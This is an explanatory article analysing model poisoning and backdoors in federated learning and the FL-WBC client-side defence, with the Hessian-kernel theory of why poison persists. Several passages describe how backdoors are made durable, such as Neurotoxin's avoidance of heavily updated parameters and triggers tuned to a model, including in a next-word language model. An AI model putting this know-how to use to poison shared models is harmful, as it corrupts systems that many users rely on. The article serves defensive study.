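# Client-side defences against model poisoning in federated learning: FL-WBC and its successors

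## What is model poisoning, and what can honest clients do about it?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model across many devices without gathering their data in one place. Each device, called a client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only its changes to a central server, which combines the changes from many clients into a new shared version. Google uses federated learning for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard, Apple for speech recognition in Siri, and the bank WeBank for predicting credit risk, according to *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025), a review of 50 works on defences.

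In model poisoning, an attacker who controls a few clients sends manipulated updates to corrupt the model that all clients share. The server never sees the clients' data, so it can do little to check whether they trained honestly. Most defences run on the server, which tries to remove or dampen suspicious updates before combining them. Client-side defences instead change how honest clients train, so that errors already in the shared model fade. In *FL-WBC* (2021), Sun, Li and colleagues proposed FL-WBC, short for "White Blood Cell for Federated Learning", which they describe as the first defence to deal with poison already in the model.

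### One round of federated averaging

The standard training algorithm is federated averaging, or FedAvg. Let there be $N$ clients, and let $W$ stand for the parameters of the model, the numbers that training adjusts. Client $k$ has a loss function $F^k(W)$, which measures how badly a model with parameters $W$ fits that client's data. FedAvg looks for the parameters that minimise the weighted sum

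$$F(W) = \sum_{k=1}^{N} p^k F^k(W),$$

where the weights $p^k$ are non-negative and add up to one. Usually a client with more data has a larger weight.

Training goes in rounds. At the start of round $t$ the server picks $K$ of the $N$ clients at random (the set $S_t$) and sends them the current parameters $W_{t-1}$. Each of these clients starts from $W^k_{t,0} = W_{t-1}$ and takes $I$ steps of gradient descent on its own data:

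$$W^k_{t,i+1} = W^k_{t,i} - \eta_{t,i}\, \nabla F^k(W^k_{t,i}, \xi^k_{t,i}).$$

Here $\xi^k_{t,i}$ is a small random batch of the client's data, $\nabla F^k$ is the gradient, which points in the direction where the loss rises fastest, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. After $I$ steps the client uploads its result and the server forms the weighted average

$$W_t = \frac{N}{K} \sum_{k \in S_t} p^k\, W^k_{t,I}.$$

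The factor $N/K$ compensates for the clients that did not take part in the round. If all clients have the same weight, $1/N$, the formula is the mean of the $K$ uploads. Sun and colleagues use $N = 100$ and $K = 10$ in their experiments, and each client goes through its data once per round in batches of 32. One of their datasets has 60,000 training images, which gives each client 600 images and about 19 steps per round.

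Khan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of federated training by scale. In "cross-silo" training, up to about a hundred organisations, such as banks or hospitals, all take part in every round. In "cross-device" training, the server reaches only a tiny fraction of thousands or even billions of phones and other small devices in each round. The difference matters for security because a handful of malicious clients is a large share of a group of hospitals but a negligible share of all those phones.

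The averaging formula does not depend on how a client produced its upload, so a malicious client can return any parameters it likes and the server will average them in the same way as an honest client's. The client can also lie about the size of its dataset to increase its weight in the average. For that reason, *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for attacks and defences, gives every client equal weight.

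### Targeted, backdoor and untargeted poisoning

In targeted poisoning, the attacker tries to make the model give chosen wrong answers on chosen inputs. In a 2018 experiment by Fung and colleagues, two fake clients were enough to make a model classify 96.2% of handwritten 1s as 7s, as reported in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025). Sun and colleagues study a narrower attack, in which the malicious clients share one image, or ten, with false labels and succeed if the shared model repeats those labels. No honest client has these images in its training data, so none corrects the model on them directly.

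A backdoor is targeted poisoning tied to a trigger, a pattern that the attacker can add to an input. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a road-sign detector that works well in ordinary use but mistakes a stop sign with a certain sticker on it for a speed limit sign. The survey also uses the term more broadly, for a model that labels green cars as frogs even though the attacker adds nothing to the picture.

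Untargeted poisoning aims to make the model worse in general. If several hospitals train a diagnostic model together and one sends updates that undermine training, the model becomes less reliable for every patient. Any routine accuracy test will show this damage. A targeted attack can leave accuracy almost unchanged, so researchers use a second measure alongside it.

### Measures, and the spread of data among clients

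The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that receive the attacker's label. Main-task accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary test inputs. A defence has to be judged on both, since a model reduced to guessing would also have a low attack success rate. Dao and colleagues measure main-task accuracy in training runs without an attack, which isolates the defence's own effect on accuracy. When the attacker has only one target image, a share is not a useful measure, so Sun and colleagues instead report the misclassification confidence, which is the probability that the model assigns to the false label.

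Results also depend heavily on how the data are distributed across clients. Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) if every client's data come from the same distribution, as when someone shuffles a dataset and divides it evenly among the clients. In practice, data are usually non-IID. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues mention hospitals that specialise in different diseases, phones that photograph cities or countryside, and sensors that store very different amounts of data. To simulate non-IID data, Sun and colleagues sort their images by label, cut them into 200 blocks and give each of the 100 clients two blocks, so each client has images from at most two of the ten classes. Other researchers use data that are naturally divided, such as handwriting grouped by writer.

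Honest clients with non-IID data send updates that differ considerably, which makes a malicious update harder to detect. About half of the works that Khan and colleagues surveyed nevertheless used IID data, which makes defence easier.

### Robust aggregation and its limits

The usual remedy is robust aggregation, in which the server replaces the average at the end of each round with a rule that limits the weight of unusual updates. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle uploaded value for each parameter. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean sorts the values for each parameter, drops a fixed share at each end and averages the rest. Krum (2017) keeps the single update that lies closest to its neighbours.

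Suppose nine clients send 0.1 for a parameter and a malicious client sends 5. The average is 0.59, while the median stays at 0.1. But if five of the ten clients send 5, the median rises to 2.55, halfway between the two values, and so does a trimmed mean that drops the four highest and four lowest values.

Sun and colleagues tested such a situation in 2021, and the result led them to look for a defence on the client side. They spread Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey images of clothing in ten classes, IID over 100 clients, ten of which trained in each round. In adversarial rounds, meaning those with an attack, one to five of the ten were malicious and pushed the model towards false labels for chosen images. With five malicious clients, neither the median nor the trimmed mean stopped the attack, and the model kept giving the wrong answers in later rounds without an attack.

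This is a severe test, because when half the uploads are malicious, a rule that uses only the uploads cannot determine which half is honest. The situation would also rarely arise by chance. In the paper's main experiments, the attacker controls five of the 100 clients, and all five are selected together in about one round in ten. If the server drew ten clients at random, it would pick all five about once in 300,000 rounds. From the 2021 test alone, one could reasonably conclude that robust aggregation is good enough except in very rare cases.

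More recent results make that position hard to defend. Dao and colleagues let the attacker control 10% of the clients, and the server picked clients at random. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, each round of ten clients therefore contained one malicious client on average. The data were non-IID and the attack ran for 300 rounds. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, averaged over 30 rounds. The fixed trigger is a constant pattern of pixels, and the optimised trigger comes from the IBA attack, which tunes the pattern to the model. FEMNIST is a set of handwritten characters divided by writer. In the last column, the malicious clients attack in a single round and scale up their updates to dominate the average.

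| Server's rule | CIFAR-10, fixed trigger | FEMNIST, fixed trigger | CIFAR-10, optimised trigger | CIFAR-10, single scaled attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 58.2 | 65.2 | 100.0 | 99.4 |
| Median | 59.5 | 26.4 | 100.0 | 49.8 |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6 | 85.6 | 100.0 | 0.8 |
| Krum | 5.1 | 0.2 | 100.0 | 75.8 |

Against the patient attack with a fixed trigger, the trimmed mean did worse than no defence. Dao and colleagues attribute this to the mildness of the malicious updates. Only 20 of the 64 images in each malicious batch carried the trigger, so the updates hardly stood out and there was little for the rule to trim. The trimmed mean stopped the scaled attack almost completely, because scaled-up updates do stand out. Krum did well against the fixed trigger but poorly against the scaled attack, in which the malicious updates lie close together and Krum tends to choose one of them.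 The figures for the optimised trigger need some caution, because on CIFAR-10 that trigger fooled the model up to 60% of the time before any poisoning.

In contrast, an untargeted attack by Khan and colleagues had no effect on a language model trained on data from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, even when the server used plain averaging. The experiment had 342,477 users as clients, with 50 in each round, and the very small share of malicious clients that Khan and colleagues consider realistic at that scale. How easily poison gets past the server therefore depends largely on the share of clients that an attacker can control.

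### Where client-side defences stand

Few defences act during client training. Khan and colleagues sort defences by the stage at which they act and find that most work at the server before aggregation. Their overview lists only FLIP, Ditto and Cronus under "local training". Ditto adds a term to the local loss to control how far a client's own model may drift from a possibly poisoned shared model, while Cronus has clients exchange predictions instead of parameters. Dao and colleagues also describe defences that act before, during or after aggregation, and name FL-WBC, FLIP and privacy noise added by each client as the client-side ones. Only one of the 17 defences in their benchmark is client-side. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, a survey by Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2026), describes FL-WBC's approach in a sentence or two, as a response to an attack that has already contaminated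 the shared model. The method finds the part of the parameter space where the attack's effect persists and perturbs it during training.

That case defines the threat model, the set of assumptions about who can do what. Sun and colleagues assume an honest server, which may or may not use robust aggregation. Honest clients follow the training protocol, including whatever the defence adds to it, and their data are correctly labelled. The attacker controls some of the clients and decides how they train. These clients share their falsely labelled images but otherwise know no more than any participant, who can see the current shared model but not other clients' data. Their local steps follow a mixture of two gradients, the ordinary one with weight $\alpha$ and the malicious objective's with weight $1-\alpha$, so that the model stays good at its main task while it learns the planted errors. A client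 with $\alpha = 1$ is honest. The threat model also assumes that the poison has already got past the server and that only honest clients train between adversarial rounds.

An honest client does not know whether the model it receives is poisoned, or for which inputs, and it cannot identify or exclude the malicious clients. It controls only its own $I$ steps of training. Because it cannot tell when an attack has happened, it must apply any defensive change to those steps in every round, so any resulting loss of accuracy also affects models that nobody has attacked. The defence helps mainly in the rounds between attacks, when only honest clients are training the model, and there are no such rounds if the attacker's clients take part in every one.

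## Why does the effect of an attack last after the attacker stops?

In their 2021 tests, Sun and colleagues found that honest training did not undo the damage after the malicious clients had left. They attribute this to the shape of the honest clients' loss. Gradient descent reverses a change in the parameters only if the change alters the gradient, and a large model's parameters can move in many directions without altering it.

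### The Hessian and its kernel

The gradient is the slope of the loss at a given setting of the model's parameters. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and it describes the curvature, or how fast the slope changes in each direction. If the parameters change by a small amount $v$, the gradient changes by about $Hv$.

In a steep-sided valley, a step up the wall changes the slope a lot, and gradient descent leads back down. A step along the level floor doesn't change the slope, so gradient descent doesn't reverse it. The directions $v$ for which $Hv = 0$ form the kernel, or null space, of the Hessian $H$. The ground can still slope in these directions, but if the slope is the same everywhere, two models that start a metre apart move downhill at the same pace and stay a metre apart.

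A direction in the kernel can involve several parameters. For example, if the loss depends only on the sum of two parameters, changing one of them alone affects the gradient, but raising one and lowering the other by the same amount does not.

### From one local step to a whole round

Sun and colleagues measure the damage by comparing two histories of the same training run. In one, the malicious clients attack. In the other, the same clients take part in the same rounds but all of them train honestly. The attack effect on parameters, or AEP, is the difference between the two resulting models:

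$$\delta_t = W_t^{\text{clean}} - W_t.$$

Nobody can calculate $\delta_t$ in real training, because the clean history never took place, but a simulation can run training both with and without the attack. Sun and colleagues also assume that how well the model serves the attacker depends mainly on $\delta_t$, and much less on the continued honest training of $W_t^{\text{clean}}$. On that assumption, an attack lasts if $\delta_t$ hardly changes from round to round.

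Now take an honest client in a round after the attack. It uses the same batches of data in both histories, so only its starting point differs. In the attacked history, one step of gradient descent takes the parameters from $W$ to $W - \eta \nabla F(W)$. In the clean history it starts from $W + \delta$ and arrives at $W + \delta - \eta \nabla F(W + \delta)$. The new difference between the two is

$$\delta - \eta\,[\nabla F(W+\delta) - \nabla F(W)] \approx \delta - \eta H \delta = (\mathbf{I} - \eta H)\,\delta.$$

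The approximation is a first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces the change in the gradient with $H\delta$. The bold $\mathbf{I}$ is the identity matrix, while the plain $I$ is still the number of local steps.

Each further step multiplies the difference by another factor of this kind, with the Hessian for the new position and the new batch. This is the chain rule applied to the $I$ steps. The server then averages the clients' results with the same weights in both histories, so the difference between the two averages is the average of the differences:

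$$\hat\delta_t = \frac{N}{K}\left[\sum_{k \in S_t} p^k \prod_{i=0}^{I-1} \left(\mathbf{I} - \eta_{t,i} H^k_{t,i}\right)\right]\hat\delta_{t-1}.$$

The hat marks an estimate. The derivation does not depend on the attacker's aim, so the formula applies to backdoors as well as to the false labels for single images that Sun and colleagues studied.

If $\delta$ lies in the kernel of every honest client's Hessian at every step, multiplying it by each factor leaves it unchanged. Averaging over equally weighted clients also leaves it unchanged, so the damage is the same after the round as before it. Sun and colleagues conclude that this is why attacks last. They add that the server has no access to the clients' Hessians, so a remedy has to come from the clients.

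The formula does not fully support the conclusion. It shows that damage in the kernel would persist, but it gives no reason to expect an ordinary attack to cause damage there.

### An example with two parameters

Suppose a model has two parameters and the Hessian $H = \mathrm{diag}(2, 0)$, so the loss curves in the first parameter and is flat in the second. The learning rate is 0.1, and the attack leaves a difference of $\delta = (1, 1)$. Each step of honest training multiplies the first component of $\delta$ by $1 - 0.1 \times 2 = 0.8$ and the second by 1. After ten steps, $\delta$ is about $(0.107, 1)$, so training has removed almost nine tenths of the damage to the first parameter but none of the damage to the second.

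The effect also lasts when the direction is only nearly flat. With a curvature of 0.01 instead of 0, the result after ten steps is about $(0.107, 0.990)$. Halving the second component would take nearly 700 steps, or about 36 rounds of 19 steps each. At the learning rate of 0.01 that Sun and colleagues used, it would take ten times as long.

| Curvature | Factor per step at $\eta = 0.1$ | Share of $\delta$ left after ten steps |
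|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.107 |
| 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.817 |
| 0.01 | 0.999 | 0.990 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 1.05 | 1.629 |

The last row describes a hilltop in the loss, where the curvature is negative. Two models that start on opposite sides of the top move apart, so honest training increases the difference between them. Neural network losses have such regions, so a difference can also last without lying in the kernel.

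### The check on Fashion-MNIST

Sun and colleagues tested their explanation in an appendix. They trained a small network with two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer on IID Fashion-MNIST data. Five malicious and five honest clients trained in each of ten adversarial rounds. The honest clients trained normally, without FL-WBC, so the experiment does not test the defence.

To obtain $\delta$, the malicious clients trained twice in each adversarial round, once honestly and once on the attacker's objective alone, and the server combined each version with the honest uploads. Sun and colleagues then averaged $H\delta$ over the clients and local steps of the following round. The mean was 3.56 for the attack at round 5, which faded fast. It was at most 0.07 for the nine later attacks, and rounded to 0.00 for six of them. After these later attacks, the model kept giving the false labels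 until the next attack.

They also added a term to the malicious clients' training that pushed $\delta$ towards the kernel. The mean fell from 3.56 to 1.06 at round 5, from 0.05 to zero at round 60, and from 0.07 to zero at round 67. All three attacks then lasted longer. This is better evidence than the correlation, because changing the quantity that is supposed to matter also changed how long the attacks lasted.

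Still, the evidence is thin. Only one of the ten attacks had a large $H\delta$. It was also the earliest, when the model was still changing quickly for other reasons, so timing alone might explain why it faded. *PerDoor* (2022), a study of persistent backdoors, found that backdoors lasted longer when the attacker inserted them at a stable point of training than at a volatile one. This fits the Hessian explanation, but it also fits a simpler one, that a model overwrites more when it is learning fast.

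$H\delta$ can also be small either because $\delta$ points in a flat direction or because $\delta$ is itself small. Telling these apart requires dividing by the size of $\delta$, which Sun and colleagues do not report alongside the means. The means can still be used to estimate how far $\delta$ should move in the next round. At a learning rate of 0.01 and 19 steps per round, a mean of 3.56 corresponds to a change of roughly 0.7, and a mean of 0.07 to roughly 0.01.

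### How far the linear approximation holds

The derivation treats the change in the gradient as proportional to $\delta$, which is reliable only when $\delta$ is small. Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, tested this kind of approximation outside federated learning. They trained a network with 4,810 parameters to recognise handwritten digits and calculated how a small change in the starting parameters would affect the trained ones. Training left the change almost unaltered in about 3,000 directions, magnified it in about 500 and shrank it in about 750.

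Training left most directions in that network unchanged, which supports the central idea. The approximation was also most reliable along those directions. For a typical one, its predictions held for changes ranging over seven orders of magnitude. For the direction that training magnified most, they broke down once the change reached a size between 0.1 and 1.

Belrose and Scherlis also found that the unchanged directions had virtually no effect on the network's answers for ordinary test images. They mattered for inputs far from the training data, such as white noise or images with inverted colours. Changes in these directions could therefore explain a lasting backdoor whose trigger makes an image unlike anything the honest clients hold. They explain the attack of Sun and colleagues less well, because its target images come from the same distribution as the honest data and only the labels are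 false. A change confined to flat directions should have little effect on the network's answer for such an image. Perhaps the attack uses directions that are only nearly flat, or perhaps an average over a whole test set hides a large effect on one image. Belrose and Scherlis did not study poisoning, so their experiment cannot show whether either explanation is correct.

The approximation is weakest early in training. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, copied a partly trained network, altered one copy slightly and trained both on identical batches, the same comparison that $\delta$ is based on. At the very start of training, changing a single weight could make the two copies reach different solutions. After only 0.5% of the training time, changes of the same size had much less effect. The distance between the copies did not grow exponentially, contrary to the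 prediction from the linearised equations.

Two networks can therefore differ widely in their parameters and both work well. After an early attack, $\delta$ might stay large or even grow while the model stops predicting the false labels. The fast recovery after round 5 does not prove that $\delta$ shrank, because Sun and colleagues tracked the loss on the malicious images, not $\delta$.

Each Hessian $H^k_{t,i}$ is also computed from a single batch of 32 images, so it has many flat directions that would not be flat for other images. To survive a round intact, $\delta$ has to lie in directions that are flat for nearly all the batches of nearly all the clients, so a measurement on one batch would overstate how much damage can persist.

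The formula also assumes that nobody attacks between the two rounds it compares. If the attacker returns, each attack adds a new difference to what remains of the old one. In the two-parameter example, if an attacker adds $(1, 1)$ before every round of ten steps, the curved component never rises much above 1.12, but the flat component grows by 1 each round.

### Why non-IID data should make it worse

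Sun and colleagues expect damage to last longer when clients hold different kinds of data. A client with images from only two classes trains only part of the network. Its Hessian then contains more zeros and probably has a larger kernel, so more of $\delta$ can lie in that kernel.

The number of zeros in the Hessian is only a rough guide to the size of its kernel. Sun and colleagues report that more than 60% of the Hessian's elements were zero in most steps of the Fashion-MNIST experiment. But a large identity matrix is almost entirely zeros and maps no direction to zero. In the earlier example of a loss that depends on the sum of two parameters, the Hessian has a kernel even though it need not contain any zeros. The argument works best when whole rows of the Hessian are zero, which happens when a client's data do not affect the gradient of a parameter at all.

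It also follows from the formula that averaging slows recovery when curvature differs between clients. Suppose ten clients train in a round, and in some direction the loss of one has curvature 2 while the losses of the other nine are flat. After ten steps at a learning rate of 0.1, the first client has reduced the damage in its copy to 0.107 of the original and the others still have all of it, so the average is 0.911. If the data were IID and all ten clients had the same average curvature, 0.2, the damage would fall to 0.817. Concentrating the same total curvature in a few clients therefore weakens the correction, though the damage still fades as long as some client with curvature in that direction takes part often enough.

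The effects of the attacks in the 2021 tests did last longer on non-IID data. With ten images shared among the malicious clients, coordinate-wise median aggregation on the server and no client-side defence, the model needed five rounds to recover on IID Fashion-MNIST and seven on non-IID Fashion-MNIST. The corresponding figures for CIFAR-10 were six and eight. These results are consistent with the explanation but don't test it, because Sun and colleagues measured $H\delta$ only for IID data.

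Honest training can remove poison by itself. With a single target image, however, the effect lasted more than ten rounds under median aggregation. Sun and colleagues suggest that ten false labels need more of the parameter space than one, so it is harder to keep all of the damage out of the directions that honest training corrects.

### Do backdoors last or fade?

Much of the later literature starts from the opposite observation, that backdoors vanish once the attacker leaves. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) treats this as well established. In its experiment with next-word prediction on Reddit text, the success rate of an ordinary backdoor attack dropped below 50% after 11 rounds and reached zero after 24. *Beyond Traditional Threats* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) likewise states that honest updates dilute a backdoor until it fails. Whether an attack's effect lasts therefore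 depends on the attack, the task and the point in training.

Zhang and colleagues nevertheless explain why attacks fade much as Sun and colleagues explain why they last. If an attack changes a weight that honest clients also need, their updates will eventually overwrite the change. Zhang and colleagues designed an attack that avoids the parameters with the largest honest updates, and its success rate stayed above 50% for 67 rounds. The damage lasted longer where honest training was less active, as one would expect from the Hessian account.

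Rarely updated parameters are not the same as flat directions, though. Zhang and colleagues selected parameters by the size of the gradient, while the Hessian's kernel depends on how the gradient changes. At the bottom of a steep valley the gradient is zero, but a push up the wall produces a large gradient, and gradient descent then leads back down. Their result supports the general claim that damage survives where honest clients do not correct it, but it is weaker evidence for the specific claim about the Hessian.

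Zhang and colleagues measured the curvature of the attacker's loss on the poisoned data. They calculated the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian (the greatest curvature in any direction) and its trace (the sum of the curvatures), and both were lower for the longer-lasting attack. When the attacker's loss is flat, honest training can move the model some way without disturbing the backdoor. Sun and colleagues leave this out when they assume that $\delta$ dominates the attacker's success. A backdoor could survive a change in $\delta$ because the attacker's loss is flat, and it could also fade while $\delta$ stays the same, because the rest of the model has moved.

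*Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) instead emphasises how distinct the backdoor task is from the main task. On this view, a trigger that only pushes inputs across an existing decision boundary gives the model no separate task to retain, and honest updates can dilute the trigger's effect. The two explanations may be compatible, since a backdoor task that shares little with the main task could well rely on parameters that honest training leaves unchanged.

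Flat losses may also make the initial damage easier to cause. *Invariant Aggregator for Defending against Federated Backdoor Attacks* (2022) points out that honest clients' gradients are small where their loss is flat, so these gradients do little to offset a malicious update in the average.

Some findings from centralised training seem to contradict the idea that backdoors lie in flat directions, because they suggest that backdoors make the loss sharper. *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* (2023) compares the Hessians of clean and backdoored models on clean training data and finds that the clean models have a smoother loss. *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) reports a similar contrast in the largest eigenvalue.

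These findings are compatible with the kernel account but don't support it. The largest eigenvalue measures curvature only in the steepest direction, so a model whose Hessian changes from $\mathrm{diag}(2, 0)$ to $\mathrm{diag}(200, 0)$ becomes much sharper, but its kernel stays the same. The 2023 paper also reports that 100 epochs of fine-tuning on a clean set about 1% the size of the training data removed the backdoor, so in that setting the damage cannot have been entirely in directions that honest training doesn't change.

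This explanation has still influenced the design of defences. FL-WBC adds noise where it estimates the curvature to be small, and *LeadFL* (Zhu, Roos and Chen, 2023) also builds a client-side defence around the Hessian of local training.

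## How does FL-WBC choose parameters, and what does it do to them?

FL-WBC changes only the local training of honest clients. After almost every gradient step, an honest client adds a little random noise to the parameters whose gradients have hardly changed since the previous step. Sun and colleagues wanted the altered training to minimise the client's own loss and also disturb the kernel of the client's Hessian, so that damage from an attack cannot persist there.

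### The algorithm

Suppose an honest client has reached step $i$ of a round and its parameters are $W_i$. The client then does the following.

1. It draws a random number $\Upsilon$ for each parameter from a Laplace distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$. This distribution has a sharp peak at zero and longer tails than the normal distribution.
2. It saves a copy of $W_i$ and takes an ordinary gradient step on the next batch, which gives the provisional result $W'_{i+1} = W_i - \eta \nabla F(W_i, \xi_i)$.
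3. For each parameter, it subtracts the previous step's movement from the new one: $D = (W'_{i+1} - W_i) - (W_i - W_{i-1})$.
4. It marks every parameter for which $|D|/\eta \le |\Upsilon|$. The marks form a mask $M$, with 1 for each marked parameter and 0 for the rest.
5. It adds noise to the marked parameters: $W_{i+1} = W'_{i+1} + \eta\, \Upsilon \odot M$, where $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry.

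The client skips steps 3 to 5 for the first batch of each round because no batch comes before it. With one pass through the data in batches of 32, a client with 32 images or fewer would take only one step per round and never add noise.

The table works through one step for four invented parameters at a learning rate of 0.01.

| Parameter | Previous movement | New gradient step | Change divided by $\eta$ | Draw $\Upsilon$ | Noise added |
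|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.15 | −0.0015 |
| 2 | −0.003 | −0.002 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.0025 |
| 3 | 0.004 | −0.001 | 0.5 | −0.30 | none |
| 4 | −0.020 | −0.020 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.0005 |

Parameter 1 has no influence on the client's loss for either batch, so any draw is large enough for it to receive noise. Parameter 3 has just reversed direction, and its draw of 0.30 is smaller than the 0.5 change in its gradient, so it receives no noise. Parameter 4 is moving quickly, but its gradient is not changing, so it also receives noise.

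The client has to keep two extra copies of the parameters, $W_i$ and $W_{i-1}$, which take up 8 megabytes for a model with a million four-byte parameters. Sun and colleagues call this storage the only overhead, but the client also has to generate a random number for every parameter at every step. It needs no further gradient calculations, which usually take most of the computation in training.

### A substitute for the Hessian

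To disturb the kernel of the Hessian directly, a client would have to compute the Hessian. It has one entry for every pair of parameters, so its size grows with the square of the number of parameters. The two convolutional layers of the small Fashion-MNIST network have 13,248 parameters if each filter has a bias, and their Hessian alone would have about 175 million entries. A model with a million parameters would have a Hessian of a trillion entries, and the client would have to recompute it at every step. Sun and colleagues rule this out as impractical.

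Sun and colleagues use the change in the gradient instead. An ordinary step moves the parameters by $-\eta$ times the gradient, so the difference between two successive movements, divided by $\eta$, gives the change in the gradient up to sign. The client already has both movements and only needs to subtract them. The learning rate must be the same in both steps, and Sun and colleagues assume it is fixed within each round.

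Sun and colleagues use this change to approximate the diagonal of the Hessian, whose entries give the curvature along each parameter separately. If all the other entries were zero, the kernel would consist of exactly the directions that change only parameters whose diagonal entries are zero, and a client could disturb it by adding noise to those parameters. They justify the approach by noting that the Hessians in their Fashion-MNIST experiment were sparse.

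A sparse matrix can still have important entries off the diagonal, though, and FL-WBC can choose only individual parameters, not combinations of them. When the loss depends only on the sum of two parameters, for example, the Hessian has a kernel even though both parameters can have large diagonal entries. If the gradient changes a lot between steps for other reasons, the client will probably mark neither parameter and so add no noise to counter damage in that kernel.

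### How much noise a parameter receives

The same random draw decides whether a parameter receives noise and how much. For a Laplace distribution, the chance that $|\Upsilon|$ is at least as large as a given change $a$ is

$$P(|\Upsilon| \ge a) = \exp\left(-\frac{\sqrt{2}\,a}{s}\right).$$

Sun and colleagues varied $s$ from 0.1 to 1 and used 0.4 in several of their main tests. They call $s$ a variance in one appendix but use it as a standard deviation in the algorithm and experiments. The table gives the chance that a parameter receives noise for three values of $s$. The last column compares the average squared noise, a common measure of noise strength, with its value if the client always added the draw.

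| Change $a$ | Chance at $s = 0.1$ | Chance at $s = 0.4$ | Chance at $s = 1$ | Average squared noise at $s = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.17 | 0.49 | 74% |
| 1 | below 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 31% |

The mask is much less selective than these probabilities suggest. At $s = 0.4$, a parameter whose gradient changed by 0.5 receives noise in only about one step in six, but that noise is large because only draws above the threshold are added. Its average size before multiplication by $\eta$ is 0.78, compared with 0.28 for a parameter whose gradient did not change. The mask therefore removes only about a quarter of the noise from the first parameter, measured by its average square. The convergence proof describes adding only the amount by which $|\Upsilon|$ exceeds the change, but the algorithm adds the whole draw.

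At $s = 0.4$, the mask may select most of the network. The number of parameters it selects depends on the usual size of the changes, which Sun and colleagues do not report, but it can be roughly estimated from their comparison with differential privacy, which limits the length of the gradient to 5 on Fashion-MNIST. A gradient of that length, spread evenly over 13,248 parameters, has entries of about 0.04. If two successive gradients were unrelated, the typical change would be about 0.06, and a parameter would have about an 80% chance of receiving noise. An uneven spread would raise the average chance, because most entries would then be smaller. *Balancing Privacy and Accuracy Using Significant Gradient Protection* (Zhang, 2024) also cites earlier work that found most gradient values in clients' updates to be close to zero.

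The noise is small. At $\eta = 0.01$ and $s = 0.4$, its standard deviation before masking is 0.004 per step. A client with 19 batches can add noise 18 times in a round. If it did so every time and training corrected none of it, the total would have a standard deviation of about 0.017. Because clients draw their noise independently, much of it cancels when the server averages their models. With ten equally weighted honest clients, the noise left in the shared model would have a standard deviation of about 0.005.

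### What the change in the gradient measures

The change in a gradient depends on both the curvature and how far the parameters have moved. To estimate curvature, a client would have to divide the change by the movement, but FL-WBC divides only by the learning rate. Suppose a parameter has curvature 2 and a gradient of 0.2. At a learning rate of 0.01, the next step moves it by 0.002, and its gradient changes by 0.004. At $s = 0.4$, its chance of receiving noise is then 98.6%, almost the same as the 100% chance for a parameter with no curvature.

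Dividing by the movement would make the estimate very unstable for parameters that barely move. Marking a curved parameter by mistake also does limited harm, since later gradient steps tend to push it back. But the example shows that a small change in the gradient is poor evidence of a flat direction, because the model may simply have settled, so that its parameters are barely moving.

Successive steps also use different batches. The two gradients would differ even if the parameters had not moved, because one batch may contain mostly shoes and the next mostly shirts. Write $g_i(W)$ for the gradient on batch $i$. Leaving noise aside, the measured change is

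$$g_i(W_i) - g_{i-1}(W_{i-1}) = [g_i(W_i) - g_i(W_{i-1})] + [g_i(W_{i-1}) - g_{i-1}(W_{i-1})].$$

The first bracket contains the effect of curvature. It covers the movement of all the parameters, so off-diagonal entries also contribute. The second bracket contains only the difference between the batches. With steps as short as 0.01 times the gradient, the second will often be larger. Variation in slope from batch to batch can then exempt a parameter from the noise even if it lies in a perfectly flat direction.

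The mask is better justified for parameters that the client's data do not use. Their gradient is zero for every batch, so both brackets are zero and these parameters lie in the kernel. It seems more accurate to describe FL-WBC as looking for parameters on which the client's data have a weak or steady effect than as estimating curvature. These include many flat directions, but also some steep ones.

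There is a further complication. The client saves its parameters after adding the noise, so the previous movement $W_i - W_{i-1}$ contains the noise from the previous step. Adding this to the measured change gives

$$\frac{D}{\eta} = -(g_i - g_{i-1}) - \Upsilon_{i-1} \odot M_{i-1}.$$

For a parameter with a gradient of zero, the first term vanishes. After a step without noise, the parameter always receives noise. In the next step, the client measures that noise as a change and adds more only if the new draw is at least as large as the old one, so a run of noisy steps continues only while the draws keep increasing. The chance of a run of at least $n$ steps is $1/n!$, so the average run lasts $e - 1$, or about 1.72 steps, and one step without noise follows. In the long run, an unused parameter receives noise in about 63% of steps. Without the stored noise, it would receive noise in every step.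 The client could avoid this by comparing the gradients themselves, or by subtracting the old noise before the comparison.

### What "identify" means

In their abstract, Sun and colleagues write that the key idea is to "identify the parameter space where long-lasting attack effect on parameters resides" and disturb it. *Linkage on Security, Privacy and Fairness in Federated Learning*, a 2024 survey, describes the method in similar terms. A reader could easily take this to mean that the client examines the model, finds the poisoned parameters and changes them.

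In every round, attacked or not, an FL-WBC client looks for parameters that its own data barely constrain, on the theory that damage from an attack would survive there. Its calculations do not use the attack effect $\delta$ or any example of a poisoned input, so it cannot tell which parameters have been poisoned. It adds as much noise to an unpoisoned parameter as to a poisoned one with the same gradients.

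Each client also makes its own mask for every batch, so clients in the same round generally mark different parameters. This matters most with non-IID data. A client whose data contains only shoes and bags may mark parameters that other clients need for recognising shirts, and the server then averages that client's noise into those parameters. Clients with shirts in their data can correct the error, but only if the server selects them.

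### Disturbing a parameter and restoring it

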